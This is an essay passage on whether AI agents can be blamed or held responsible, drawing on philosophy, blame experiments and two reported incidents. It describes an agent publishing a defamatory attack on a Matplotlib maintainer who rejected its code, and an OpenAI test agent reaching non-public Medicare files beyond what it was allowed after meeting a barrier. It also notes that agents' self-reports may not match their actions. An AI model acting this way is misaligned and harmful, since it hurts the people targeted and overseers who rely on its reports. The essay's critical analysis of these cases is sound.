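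Remorse involves concern for the person harmed, which correction leaves out. A nurse who feels remorse over an injury thinks about the person she injured, and would do so even if she were retiring tomorrow and could never repeat the mistake. She may also want to apologise and help. The dispensing agent's correction mechanism affects only future doses, so it would have no purpose on the agent's last day of use.

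Doctors sometimes make a justified decision and still feel responsible for the harm it caused, because no available option met all their obligations. Medical ethicists call this feeling moral residue. In the Undark opinion piece *Autonomous AI Agents Have an Ethics Problem*, Adam Schiavi, a critical care doctor and bioethicist, argues that an AI agent can simulate regret but cannot bear a sanction, repair the damage, apologise or ask for forgiveness.

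He is too pessimistic about repair, since an agent could retract a false statement or call for help when a patient stops breathing. His pessimism about apology is better justified. A victim who accepts an apology usually believes that the other person understands what he did to her. If the dispensing agent expresses deep regret but its engineers have built only the dosing correction, the apology misleads her. Expressing regret without any correction would be worse, because nurses might then trust the agent when they should not.

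Correcting a machine can be enough for safety even if the machine does not suffer, and perhaps enough for everything people have a right to demand of it. But correction does not replace remorse in the sense that matters to many victims, and engineers should be careful about making it look as if it does.

### What blame is for

Blame does not have to involve punishment. It can be an angry remark, resentment that nobody else notices, or quietly removing someone from a list of friends. Altehenger and Menges consider six valuable functions of blame and ask whether it could still serve them if its target were an AI system. If it could serve enough of them, they argue, people have a *pro tanto* reason to blame such systems, meaning a reason that others may outweigh. They limit this claim to systems that represent the world, have goals, and act on both.

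They think only retribution would be lost, because blame does not seem to harm AI systems, and they doubt that retribution was worth having.

Blame can change a system's behaviour if the system can recognise it and learn from it. The system might pass complaints to a human supervisor, who adjusts its priorities if the complaints are fair. Or it might train on many examples of blame and then learn from new complaints by itself. Altehenger and Menges see no obstacle to this in principle, and even some advantages over people. Weakness of will cannot stop the system from acting on a lesson it has learned, and a well-programmed system would not respond to criticism by accusing its critic.

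The first advantage depends on whether the system has learned the right lesson. A model whose decisions change with the wording, like those Libert and colleagues tested, may learn from one complaint but repeat the mistake when someone describes the situation differently.

Blame can also start a conversation about what was wrong with an act. If a woman tells a cruel joke about a friend and he blames her for it, she can explain herself, learn how he sees it, and ask for forgiveness. Altehenger and Menges doubt that current AI systems can take part in such a conversation, because even their designers cannot understand why they reach one conclusion rather than another. Software that makes its decisions intelligible would help, but it might still fail to understand a challenge to those decisions.

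But people can have a moral conversation without the wrongdoer. They still discuss American slaveholders and German Nazis, who are dead and cannot explain or apologise, and these discussions help people think about right and wrong. Altehenger and Menges argue that people could likewise discuss a self-driving car that puts its passengers' speed above pedestrians' safety. They conclude that blame would keep this part of its conversational function even if no machine could ever answer.

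Blame as a form of protest is even easier to justify when its target is a machine. By blaming someone, a victim puts it on record that he should not have treated her that way. It makes sense to protest against a dictator who will never hear of it, so pedestrians can protest against the car whether or not it understands them.

Blaming a machine could also serve as **signalling**, a function of blame that Altehenger and Menges take from David Shoemaker and Manuel Vargas. Someone who objects to a colleague's racist joke shows bystanders which norms she cares about and shows the victim that she is on his side. If a robot waiter served white customers first, an angry remark to it could do the same.

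The last function is **managing relationships**. On T. M. Scanlon's account, to blame someone is to recognise that they have damaged a relationship and to adjust one's attitudes to them. For example, an employer who finds that his butler draws up the staff plan carelessly may give the job to someone else. If an AI system doing the job starts to put bargain-hunting ahead of the plan, its users can stop relying on it for much the same reason. Altehenger and Menges answer the objection that the system isn't human by pointing out that people also revise their relationships with charities, ferry companies and pets.

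These comparisons are weaker than they look. When people condemn a slaveholder, they mean that he wronged others and should have known better, which is true even though he can no longer hear them. If they say the same about the car, it may be false. They could instead say that the car has dangerous priorities, which would also start a conversation, record a protest, and show concern for pedestrians. That would criticise the car's design, or the people who chose it, without blaming the car. A family that stops using an unreliable lift has also changed how it relates to the lift, but nobody would call that blame. Altehenger and Menges can answer that the AI system has goals and the lift does not. That difference is real, but their account of protest and signalling depends mostly on the people who blame and very little on what the target is like.

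### When blame makes sense but nobody deserves it

Altehenger and Menges distinguish whether it makes sense to blame an AI system from whether the system is blameworthy. Whether a system deserves blame doesn't settle whether blaming it would achieve anything, or vice versa.

They think the second question cannot be ignored. In their view, blame is *fully* appropriate only when the agent deserves it. They cite List's view that nothing in principle prevents future AI systems from being responsible, but also consider what follows if he is wrong.

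Blaming someone who does not deserve it is usually unfair because blame hurts. If blame cannot hurt an AI system, that objection disappears, and the useful functions of blame may be enough to justify it. This is a good answer to the complaint that people would be treating the machine unjustly, but they could still be saying something untrue about it. For example, a nurse who shouts "you should have known better" at the dispensing agent wrongs nobody, but she may be mistaken that it should have known better.

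A more practical worry is that blaming the machine lets a guilty designer or company escape attention. Altehenger and Menges accept this and reply that their reason for blaming AI systems can be outweighed. They add that sometimes no person is to blame, or the guilty person is absent while a victim needs support at once, as in the restaurant with the robot waiter. These exceptions are plausible, but applying them requires knowing whether a person is to blame, and after an accident often nobody knows that yet.

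### The Matplotlib case

People had a real case to argue about in February 2026, when Scott Shambaugh closed a code change proposed by an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh, who describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free library for drawing graphs in the Python programming language that people download about 130 million times a month. The agent ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run largely unsupervised agents on their own computers. Matplotlib required a human contributor who understood any new code, and its maintainers had also reserved this task for beginners.

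The agent then looked up Shambaugh's past contributions and published a long attack on him. It accused him of prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened by AI and was protecting his "little fiefdom". It linked to the attack in the discussion of its code and added, "Judge the code, not the coder" (Willison, 2026). A second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), described the episode as a public battle and claimed that the agent's code was 36 per cent faster.

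The agent later apologised in the discussion and in another post. The blogger DeepakNess quotes its promise to "do better about reading project policies before contributing". However, Shambaugh reports that it kept submitting code to other projects, and the attack stayed online after the apology.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had followed a link directly to its blog. One reader of Shambaugh's account argued that the agent had taken responsibility by apologising after an emotional outburst. Another commented on a later post that there was "NO ONE THERE" for him to fight with.

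The agent's operator eventually came forward anonymously and called the project a social experiment. The operator said that nobody told the agent to attack Shambaugh, that nobody read the post before it appeared, and that when the agent reported criticism, the operator replied only "you should act more professional". The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open source developer* quotes the operator's apology if the experiment had "personally harmed" Shambaugh. The agent ran for six days after publishing the attack.

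The operator also released the file that described the agent's personality. It called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down if it was right, but also not to be an "asshole". Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. He put the probability at 75 per cent that the agent wrote and published the attack on its own, 20 per cent that the operator directed it, and 5 per cent that a human only pretended to be an agent. His evidence included a record of 59 hours of almost continuous activity, with the attack coming eight hours in. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* was more sceptical, calling Rathbun an "alleged" agent and warning that people exaggerate what such agents do.

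The case supports Altehenger and Menges on protest and signalling. By publishing his account, Shambaugh put it on record that the attack was false and unacceptable, and he did not need the agent to agree. He also wrote his reply in the code discussion mostly to teach future agents that might read the page how to contribute, an unusual attempt to change behaviour by addressing the wrongdoer's successors.

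Justifying blame by its functions has a weakness, because blame can fulfil them even when it is aimed at the wrong target. Readers who protested against the agent would have gained just as much if the operator had typed every word of the attack. Schiavi calls it "responsibility laundering" when people use an agent to avoid answering for what they set in motion. The operator's claim not to know why the agent had done it comes close to this. A commenter compared it to someone pulling a trigger without looking and then denying that it was his fault.

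The evidence about changing behaviour is mixed. The agent made no other attacks, perhaps because it had learned something, or perhaps only because nobody else provoked it. It also answered a refusal with an accusation, which Altehenger and Menges say a well-programmed system would avoid. Because the agent started each session afresh and relied on files for its memory, criticism could have a lasting effect only if something about it was saved in those files.

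Shambaugh compares the agent with the news site Ars Technica, whose coverage of the story included quotations from him that an AI tool had invented. The site withdrew the article and the reporter apologised. Readers knew whom to blame, and both the reporter and the site had reputations to protect. Anyone can copy, edit or rename an agent, so losing its reputation may have no consequences for it. Tracing an agent to its operator is therefore more useful than finding a better way to reproach it.

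### Apologies from language models

In a note, Altehenger and Menges consider whether language models already have moral conversations with people. They doubt it, because language models cannot explain or justify how they reached their decisions, and it is unclear whether the models can ask for or receive forgiveness. The journal accepted their paper in April 2023, when few people had used an agent that could publish its own blog.

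The Matplotlib agent went further than they expect in their note. It gave reasons for its actions, apologised for them, promised to change, and even argued about its own responsibility. In a comment that Shambaugh quotes, it rejected the comparison between an operator and a boss, arguing that a boss can retrain or dismiss a subordinate while an operator can do little more than add a note to an agent's instructions. This argument was relevant but bad, since an operator can also switch the agent off. In the same comment, the agent seemed to claim that it had deployed itself, and Shambaugh advises against reading much into it.

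Language models can produce both sides of a moral conversation, but what they say may not have the right connection with what they do. The reasons a model gives may not be the ones that produced its behaviour. The apology may have been a response to the instruction to act more professionally, and people tend to think less of an apology when the person's employer asked for it.

The operator said that the agent switched between models from several companies, so the model that apologised may not have been the one that wrote the attack. A person who apologises for something a colleague did can speak for their employer, but cannot express the colleague's remorse. If they were different models, the agent was apologising for its own action only if sharing a name, a blog and a set of files is enough to make them the same agent.

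A better-designed agent could overcome some of these problems by keeping a record of its promises, checking that record before acting, and taking down an accusation once it had admitted the accusation was false. It would then have much of what Altehenger and Menges found missing in 2023. Whether anyone could forgive it would still depend on whether it had understood what it did.

### Whom people blame in experiments

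Researchers have also asked people how much they blame machines. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026), participants from the UK and the US read an invented story in which an AI system and its user contribute to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated, among other things, how much each had caused the losses and how much blame each deserved, on scales from 0 to 100.

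In the first study, with 50 participants, the user only asked the AI system to make money, and the system chose to hack the accounts. Participants gave the system an average blame score of 78.4, compared with 45 for the user. The second study, with 52 to 56 people per version, varied how much the system decided for itself. In the third, with about 80 people per version, the AI system gave the instruction and a human did the hacking.

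| What happened | Blame for the human | Blame for the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| The human tells the AI system to hack accounts | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The human asks for money, and the AI system decides to hack | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI system chooses both the goal and the hacking | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| The AI system tells the human to hack accounts | about 87 | about 57 |
| The AI system asks for money, and the human decides to hack | about 94 | about 25 |

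When a human and an AI system are involved in a crime and one tells the other to commit it, people blame the human more, whether the human gives the instruction or carries it out. When one asks the other only for money, people blame whoever decides to steal it. Carro and Lagnado think the difference is due to autonomy. A human can refuse a criminal instruction, while people may think an AI system has little choice.

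The score of 49.4 in the third row is striking because the user did not ask for money. Participants may have wanted to find a human culprit, as Danaher would expect, but they may also have thought that people should supervise the systems they use.

In the fourth study, 159 participants read versions that included the system's developer. The developer had either discovered before release that the system could attack banks or not run the tests that might have revealed this. Participants blamed the developer about equally in both cases. Including the developer lowered the user's scores, especially when the user had made an innocent request, but hardly changed the AI system's. These results offer mild reassurance that people who blame a machine can still blame the company that made it. However, Carro and Lagnado also cite a 2024 study by Joo in which seeing a mind in an AI system led people to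 blame the system more and hold the human less accountable.

The fifth study split the AI system into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out, with 80 people reading each version. When the user had asked only for money, the model received a blame score of 69.9 and the tool 79.3. The user's score was 28.2, compared with 49.7 when the story described a single system, even though the user made the same request in both stories.

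Earlier findings differ on whether people blame machines more or less than humans. Carro and Lagnado report that Franklin and colleagues (2021) found people blaming self-driving systems more than humans. Stuart and Kneer (2021) found that people tended to blame machines less. They had 513 American participants read about "Jarvis", who manages a farm's potato fields and uses a fertiliser that pollutes groundwater. Depending on the version, Jarvis was an employee, a company or a robot, and either knew about the pollution or did not. In some versions dry weather made the pollution severe and many people fell ill, while in others heavy rain prevented any harm.

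Whether the agent knew about the pollution had by far the largest effect on how wrong participants judged the act and how much they blamed the agent. Participants judged the act about equally wrong whoever did it, and blamed the company about as much as the human employee. But when people fell ill, they blamed the robot less than either. When the robot knew about the pollution, they blamed it less if it caused harm than if rain prevented the harm. Stuart and Kneer suggest that after a real disaster people look for a human who is truly responsible. The difference was small and only just statistically significant, so it needs further testing. If it is real, it is a problem for engineers who want machines to learn from blame, because a machine would receive the mildest criticism after doing the most harm.

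### What people do and what is justified

None of these experiments tests whether a machine deserves blame. Carro and Lagnado call their approach descriptive, and Stuart and Kneer acknowledge that people may be wrong to blame machines. Participants may also have used the word loosely, as drivers do when they blame the brakes. Stuart and Kneer checked for similarly loose talk about knowledge by giving participants the option of saying that the robot "had information" about the pollution. Participants were no more inclined to choose this cautious wording for the robot than for the human, but nobody ran the same check on blame.

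Stuart and Kneer reply that widespread blame for machines would eventually matter morally and legally even if it were mistaken. That prediction seems right, because juries often rely on common sense about causes and companies will want to know whom the public will blame. But the blame would still be mistaken, just as a billion people's blame did not make Champagne's tourist a spy.

The experiments matter to arguments about whether people should blame machines, because those arguments rest on factual assumptions. Altehenger and Menges accept that blaming a system may draw attention away from a guilty person, and researchers can measure how often that happens. Judging by the fifth study, a company might encourage it by describing its product as several agents instead of one. But whether the user deserves a score nearer 50 or nearer 28 depends on what the user did and knew, which was the same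 in both stories.

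## When people and machines share responsibility, what falls to the machine?

Participants in Carro and Lagnado's experiments blamed a user less for the same request when the story split the AI system into two components. Real accidents usually have many more contributors. The hospital's overdose involved the engineers who trained the dispensing agent, the manager who decided how many pumps one pharmacist should watch, the pharmacist herself, and perhaps a nurse who checked the pump at the bedside. If the agent is also responsible, each of these people may seem a little less so.

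### Many hands

When many people contribute to an outcome, it can be hard to work out who was responsible for what. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two 737 MAX airliners that crashed in late 2018 and early 2019. Investigators found design errors, human errors, a lack of training and problems in the culture of the organisations involved.

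Computers can make the problem worse by leading people to check things less carefully. One operator of the Therac-25 radiation machine had got used to ignoring its cryptic error messages, most of which had nothing to do with patient safety. As a result, she failed to notice that the machine was about to overdose a patient. She may have been careless, but the people who designed the messages had given her a reason to stop reading them.

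People can also trust a machine too much. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The crews of two nearby warships had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but they did not dispute the Vincennes' identification. Their captains thought the Vincennes' computerised defence system, Aegis, gave its crew information they lacked. Something similar could happen on the ward. The pharmacist might pass a dose because the dispensing agent has checked it, and the nurse might then pass it because both the agent and the pharmacist have.

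Someone may still be to blame. Several people on those ships could have acted differently, and perhaps more than one of them should have. The problem of many hands is mainly the difficulty of identifying those people, which investigators with good records and enough time can sometimes overcome.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines create a responsibility gap that no investigation could close. People normally hold a manufacturer or operator responsible for what a machine does because they can predict and control it. A learning machine keeps changing its behaviour after it leaves the factory, so eventually neither can predict or control it. Matthias concluded that it would then be unfair to hold either responsible. He also thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, so he expected the gap to grow.

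Critics deny that unpredictability has this effect. A man who lets an untrained dog off its lead in a playground cannot predict whether it will bite anyone, or which child, but he is to blame if it does, because he should have known that it might. The company likewise couldn't foresee that its dispensing agent would give this patient 50 milligrams, but it could foresee that an agent that adjusts its own calculations might get a dose badly wrong. Like the dog owner, the company and the hospital had control before the agent acted. The company could have tested the agent for longer or set a maximum dose, and the hospital could have refused to connect it to the pumps.

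In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), Tigard denies the gap for a different reason. He argues that responsibility is a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies, including by treating them as responsible in some respects. This fits his view that being held responsible is a large part of being responsible. Anyone who rejects that view will find his argument less convincing than the one about the dog.

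The reply about the dog works only if the harm was of a foreseeable kind. What people can foresee depends partly on what has happened before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an early case, discussed by Batya Friedman, of a programmer who released a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread much faster than he had expected. Nobody would accept his failure to expect this as an excuse today, but Friedman asks whether he was negligent when even experts had little experience of worms.

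There may therefore be gaps in responsibility when a technology is new, but they should shrink as people learn what it can do. Matthias predicted almost the reverse. A few harms will always surprise everyone, even when all the people involved have taken reasonable care. Perhaps nobody deserves blame for these, as with many deaths from lightning, and the lack of a person to blame does not make the machine blameworthy.

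### Distributed morality

Some harms result from acts that are each too small to be wrong. Suppose one engineer makes the dispensing agent's alarms slightly less sensitive because nurses complain about the noise. Another slightly shortens the delay before a dose goes out, and a manager gives each pharmacist one more pump. Each change is harmless on its own, but together they let the overdose through. Luciano Floridi calls such cases distributed morality, a term that covers good and bad outcomes of interactions among people, machines and organisations, even if no single contribution matters much morally.

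In a 2016 paper on what he calls faultless responsibility, Floridi proposes that by default everyone and everything in the network that helped to cause the outcome should count as fully responsible for it, whatever they intended. One of his models is strict liability, under which a court can hold someone liable without finding them at fault. The other is backpropagation, which engineers use to train neural networks. When a neural network makes an error, backpropagation works backwards through its connections and adjusts each according to its effect on the error.

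Floridi's proposal gives every contributor a reason to do better next time. It also allows a machine to be responsible without reducing anyone else's responsibility, since each contributor is fully responsible. But a connection in a neural network has done nothing wrong when training adjusts it, and a pharmacist whose screen showed 5 milligrams would reasonably object if her colleagues called her fully responsible and meant that she deserved blame. Floridi can answer that "faultless" responsibility does not imply blame. His proposal is then a good way to decide who should help fix the system, but it leaves open who, if anyone, acted badly.

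### Measuring a contribution

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern propose a way to measure how much each contributor to an outcome mattered, whereas causation is usually treated as all-or-nothing. They give each cause a degree of responsibility of 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that cause decided the outcome. Anything that is not a cause scores 0.

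For example, suppose a candidate wins an election 11–0. No single voter could have changed the outcome by switching sides, because the candidate would still have won 10–1. If five other voters had already switched, the result would have been 6–5, and one more switch would have changed the winner. So k is 5, and each of the eleven voters scores 1/6. If the candidate instead wins 6–5, any one of the six winning voters could have changed the outcome, so k is 0 and each of them scores 1.

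Suppose a wrong dose in the hospital passes the dispensing agent, the pharmacist and then the nurse, any of whom could have stopped it. Each is decisive without any other change, so all three score 1.

The score is lower when each contributor's action would have been enough on its own. In *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, Beckers (2023) discusses two assassins who shoot the same victim in the heart at the same moment. Neither could have saved the victim by not shooting unless the other had also not shot, so k is 1 and each scores 1/2.

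| Case | Other changes needed (k) | Score for each cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eleven voters in an 11–0 win | 5 | 1/6 | 11/6 |
| Six winning voters in a 6–5 win | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Agent, pharmacist and nurse | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Two assassins | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |

The totals differ because the scores are not shares of a fixed sum, so giving the machine a score doesn't necessarily lower the pharmacist's. If the hospital removed the dispensing agent and a doctor's mistake led to the same wrong dose, the pharmacist would still score 1 for letting it through.

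But it can do so if the machine alone would have been enough to cause the harm. Suppose a nurse types in ten times the right dose, the agent independently calculates the same wrong figure, and either order is enough to make the pump deliver that dose. The nurse now scores 1/2, although she would have scored 1 if the agent had calculated correctly. Yet she was equally careless in both cases. The assassins are an even clearer example, since hardly anyone would think that hiring a second assassin makes the first only half as guilty.

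These examples show that the score measures causal responsibility. In the overdose case, the electricity supply also scores 1, because the pump would have delivered nothing without it. So does the doctor who correctly prescribed 5 milligrams, because there would have been no dose without a prescription. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (Halpern, 2014) also considers a refined definition of cause that accounts for what is normal or typical. This helps explain why investigators mention the wrong figure and not the electricity. But a dispensing agent, like a failing battery, can do something abnormal without doing something wrong.

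Chockler and Halpern separately define a degree of blame, which takes account of what an agent believes. It is roughly the agent's average degree of responsibility across the situations it thinks it might be in, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. Suppose the pharmacist's screen shows 5 milligrams, and she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the real dose is dangerous and the nurse will miss it. Her degree of responsibility for letting it through would be 1 in that situation and 0 otherwise, so her degree of blame is 0.001. If the screen shows 50 in red and she thinks the chance is nine in ten, her degree of blame is 0.9.

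This comes closer to ordinary blame, but the result depends on whose beliefs go into the calculation. If she is reading a magazine and never looks at the screen, she may still think the chance is one in a thousand. A calculation based on her own beliefs then gives her almost no blame, though most people would blame her for not looking. To match that judgment, an investigator has to use the beliefs she should have had, which the formula does not supply. The calculation also works for any machine that stores probabilities, whether or not the machine understands why an overdose matters.

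### Beckers's definition for AI systems

Beckers wants a definition of moral responsibility that people can apply to current AI systems and that the systems can also use when they make decisions. It therefore has to assume very little about what an agent is. On his general scheme, an agent is responsible for an outcome if it meets three conditions:

- **Control:** the agent had control over what it did.
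- **Cause:** what it did caused the outcome.
- **Knowledge:** the agent believed it could have avoided being responsible for the outcome by doing something else.

Beckers assumes, without arguing for it, that an AI system has control whenever its action results from the correct operation of its program. This conveniently separates a decision from a breakdown, such as a burnt-out circuit, but it is a much weaker standard than what philosophers usually mean by control. By this standard, a man with an overwhelming compulsion to steal might have control, since he could be operating exactly as his brain is organised to.

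Beckers bases his causal condition on a test from the lawyer Richard Wright, under which something is a cause if it is a necessary part of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. Porter and colleagues use a version of the same test. Beckers adds a comparison with what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

The original knowledge condition is circular because it uses "responsible" to explain responsibility. Beckers replaces that wording with two requirements. An agent should minimise the probability of the outcome and, where possible, the probability that its own act causes it. An agent meets the knowledge condition if it believes it could have done better on these requirements.

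The assassin example shows why Beckers needs the second requirement. If one assassin is certain that the other will shoot and kill, he cannot make the victim's death less likely. He would not be responsible under a definition based only on the probability of death. But he can still be responsible under Beckers's definition, because he could have avoided being one of the killers. Beckers gives priority to the first requirement, so an agent should not make a death more likely just to avoid being one of the killers.

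Suppose the dispensing agent estimates that a 5-milligram dose has a one in ten thousand chance of harming the patient and a 50-milligram dose has a one in three chance. It delivers 50 milligrams because its training rewarded it for keeping patients quiet. If its program ran correctly and the dose caused the harm, the agent meets all of Beckers's conditions for responsibility. It would not meet them if it had calculated that 50 milligrams was the safer dose, or if it never estimated the risk of harm. A company could therefore keep its products from ever being responsible by giving them no information about danger.

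Beckers defines only responsibility for consequences, which leaves out, for example, a captain's responsibility for everything that happens on her ship. He also treats responsibility as necessary but not sufficient for blame or praise. To decide whether an agent responsible for an outcome is also blameworthy for it, one must ask how bad the outcome was, what the alternatives were, and what the agent would have had to sacrifice to avoid it.

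Beckers's definition does not depend on whether the outcome is good or bad, so an agent can be responsible in this sense for something with no moral importance. A navigation program that knowingly picks the slower of two routes is responsible for a late arrival. If the lateness ruined a wedding, the outcome would matter to people, but the program would be no better at understanding why. A machine could therefore meet the definition without anything like the moral understanding or responsiveness to moral reasons that many philosophers require. It would meet some of the conditions for being blameworthy, but not necessarily the disputed ones.

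The definition may be more useful to engineers than to anyone deciding whom to blame. Beckers suggests that designers could make an AI system try to avoid becoming responsible for harmful outcomes, which would be a good rule for the dispensing agent. Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü wanted functional responsibility to serve a similar purpose, getting machines to behave well.

### Responsibility laundering

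Even if a machine's responsibility doesn't reduce people's responsibility in principle, talking about it might help them escape blame in practice. Schiavi's *Undark* article on "responsibility laundering" mainly argues against proposals to make AI agents legal persons. He argues that personhood is a tool for assigning rights and duties, and that giving it to something that cannot bear sanctions would create actors whose harms everyone has to deal with but nobody is to blame for.

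Schiavi would instead give every agent a written limit on what it may do, to whom and with what data. A publicly named person would authorise this limit and remain answerable even if the agent exceeded it. Anyone harmed could trace the agent's act back to this person, who could switch the agent off at any time without penalty.

This would have helped Shambaugh, who could not find out who ran the agent that attacked him. In a large company, it could produce a new kind of scapegoat. Suppose the hospital names the ward's senior pharmacist as the person answerable for the dispensing agent, but the company can change the agent's software overnight without telling her. She would be easy to trace but might have had no way to prevent the overdose. Schiavi would reject this arrangement because he asks for someone "whose authority is real", but a hospital looking for a convenient name might accept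 it.

Keith Miller's committee, whose draft Dodig-Crnkovic and Çürüklü endorsed, holds that everyone who designs, develops or deploys a machine shares responsibility for its foreseeable effects. Under the second rule in its document, usually known as "The Rules", a person's responsibility does not shrink just because more people become involved. Chockler and Halpern's three scores of 1 share this feature, though the committee was writing about people's moral responsibility, not causes.

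A company can still blame the machine whatever the rules say. Holding everyone who worked on a product responsible can also leave a victim with no specific person to ask, which is the problem of many hands again. Schiavi's named person and the committee's wider circle of responsible people work better together, because one person gives the explanation and the inquiry can still cover everyone who should have foreseen the harm.

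Someone independent also needs to judge what was foreseeable. A company has a strong incentive to say that it could not have expected what its agent did, and often only the company has the test results that would show whether this is true.

### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government website that reports statistics about Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) called it possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI was testing the agent internally and had asked it to find information about public spending on medicines. The agent saw aggregate statistics and the names of internal files. OpenAI said it found no evidence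 that the agent had opened patients' records.

Documents tabled in the Australian parliament later gave more detail. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body.

The agent was a cause of the breach, because the files would have stayed closed if it had stopped when it met a barrier. They would also have stayed closed if OpenAI had run the test without a live internet connection, or if the government's website had been secure. All three factors score 1 on Chockler and Halpern's measure. This is correct in that each side had something to fix, but few people would conclude that the government was as much at fault as the company. Failing to secure a website can be careless, but it does not make the owner share an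 intruder's guilt.

It is harder to say whether the agent was responsible in Beckers's sense. The agent easily meets his control condition if the program ran as it should. Whether it meets the knowledge condition depends on whether it represented the access as unauthorised and had some idea that it could avoid that access. Its earlier failure to get non-public data may suggest it could tell that some information was off limits, but it may have registered only that one route to an answer did not work. OpenAI could look for evidence in the agent's records, although the reasons a model writes down may not be what produced its behaviour.

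People did answer for the breach, but slowly. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September, the company emailed an address that the agency in charge of Medicare uses for security tips from the public, and the agency did not notice the message until the following afternoon. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's office heard about the breach nine days after the email, and he then complained directly to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman.

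On 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, he began by apologising and said, "We should have handled our responsibilities better." He promised that OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately in future and review its agents' tests back to November 2025. Altman declined to attend. *OpenAI admits Australian govt website breach response 'not good enough'* (Dar, 2026) quotes Kwon's explanation that staff had seen the breach as a technical matter and so wrote to their technical counterparts.

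Much of Australia's complaint was about the month between the company's discovery of the breach and its email. No machine made the decisions that caused that delay. Calling the agent responsible for the breach would not have made it responsible for the company's silence, and might easily have drawn attention away from that silence.

Although OpenAI did not blame the agent instead of itself, its first statement said that "our models took actions we did not intend", and Kwon called the breach accidental. Both claims may well be true, but they draw attention to what the company intended, when what it should have foreseen matters more. In June, OpenAI might have said with some justification that it had never seen an agent break into a government website during research. It is less plausible that it could not have foreseen *some* unauthorised access from an agent with fewer safeguards and an internet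 connection.

With every incident, it gets harder for a company to say it could not have foreseen what its agent would do. Live Science's *Who's responsible when an AI agent goes rogue?* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 test runs. In some of the tests, set-up mistakes had made the task difficult or impossible to complete as intended, and the agents looked for ways round the obstacle. After results like these, a company that gives an agent an almost impossible task and internet access can hardly claim to be surprised if the agent takes unsanctioned actions.

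Assigning responsibility was harder under the law than it would be under "The Rules". Criminal liability often depends on knowledge or intent, and an AI system is not a legal person, so nobody could prosecute the agent. Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) reported that several experts wanted the company charged. The Australian Federal Police later said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun a criminal investigation. That does not show that OpenAI acted lawfully. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges for that reason, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

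In November, the government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the incident. One was to consider reforming the criminal law, for which the review suggested a new "failure to prevent" offence. A company would commit it if an AI model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

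The proposed offence attributes the harmful conduct to the model and the crime to the company. So the law can describe a machine as having done something wrong without excusing anyone else, provided it also assigns someone the duty to prevent that wrong. This counts against the strongest version of the laundering objection, on which any talk of a machine's conduct helps people escape responsibility. It also supports Schiavi's insistence that someone other than the machine must answer, since without the new offence the description of the model's conduct might have no legal consequences.

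The government also plans to make companies report misaligned behaviour and security incidents. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both told parliament they would welcome a duty to report breaches by their agents. They acknowledged that notifying anyone was voluntary at the time.

Calling the agent *morally* responsible would add little, if anything, to this. Investigators can say that the agent chose an unauthorised route after meeting an obstacle, and engineers can use that finding to change how OpenAI trains and contains its models. Kwon gave Australians the explanation and apology they were owed, and he could at least say what the company had failed to do. An apology from the agent would have told them much less, and its developers at OpenAI might have been tempted to offer nothing more.

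OpenAI could have given the agent clearer instructions, requiring it to stop whenever a website refused access and to report any barrier it had crossed. If the agent had reliably done so, the company might have known about the breach in June instead of August. But Loris Degioanni, the founder of a cybersecurity company, told Live Science that real oversight cannot depend on an agent's own reports, because they may not match what it did. OpenAI would still have needed people to compare the agent's report with independent records and to send the email to Canberra.
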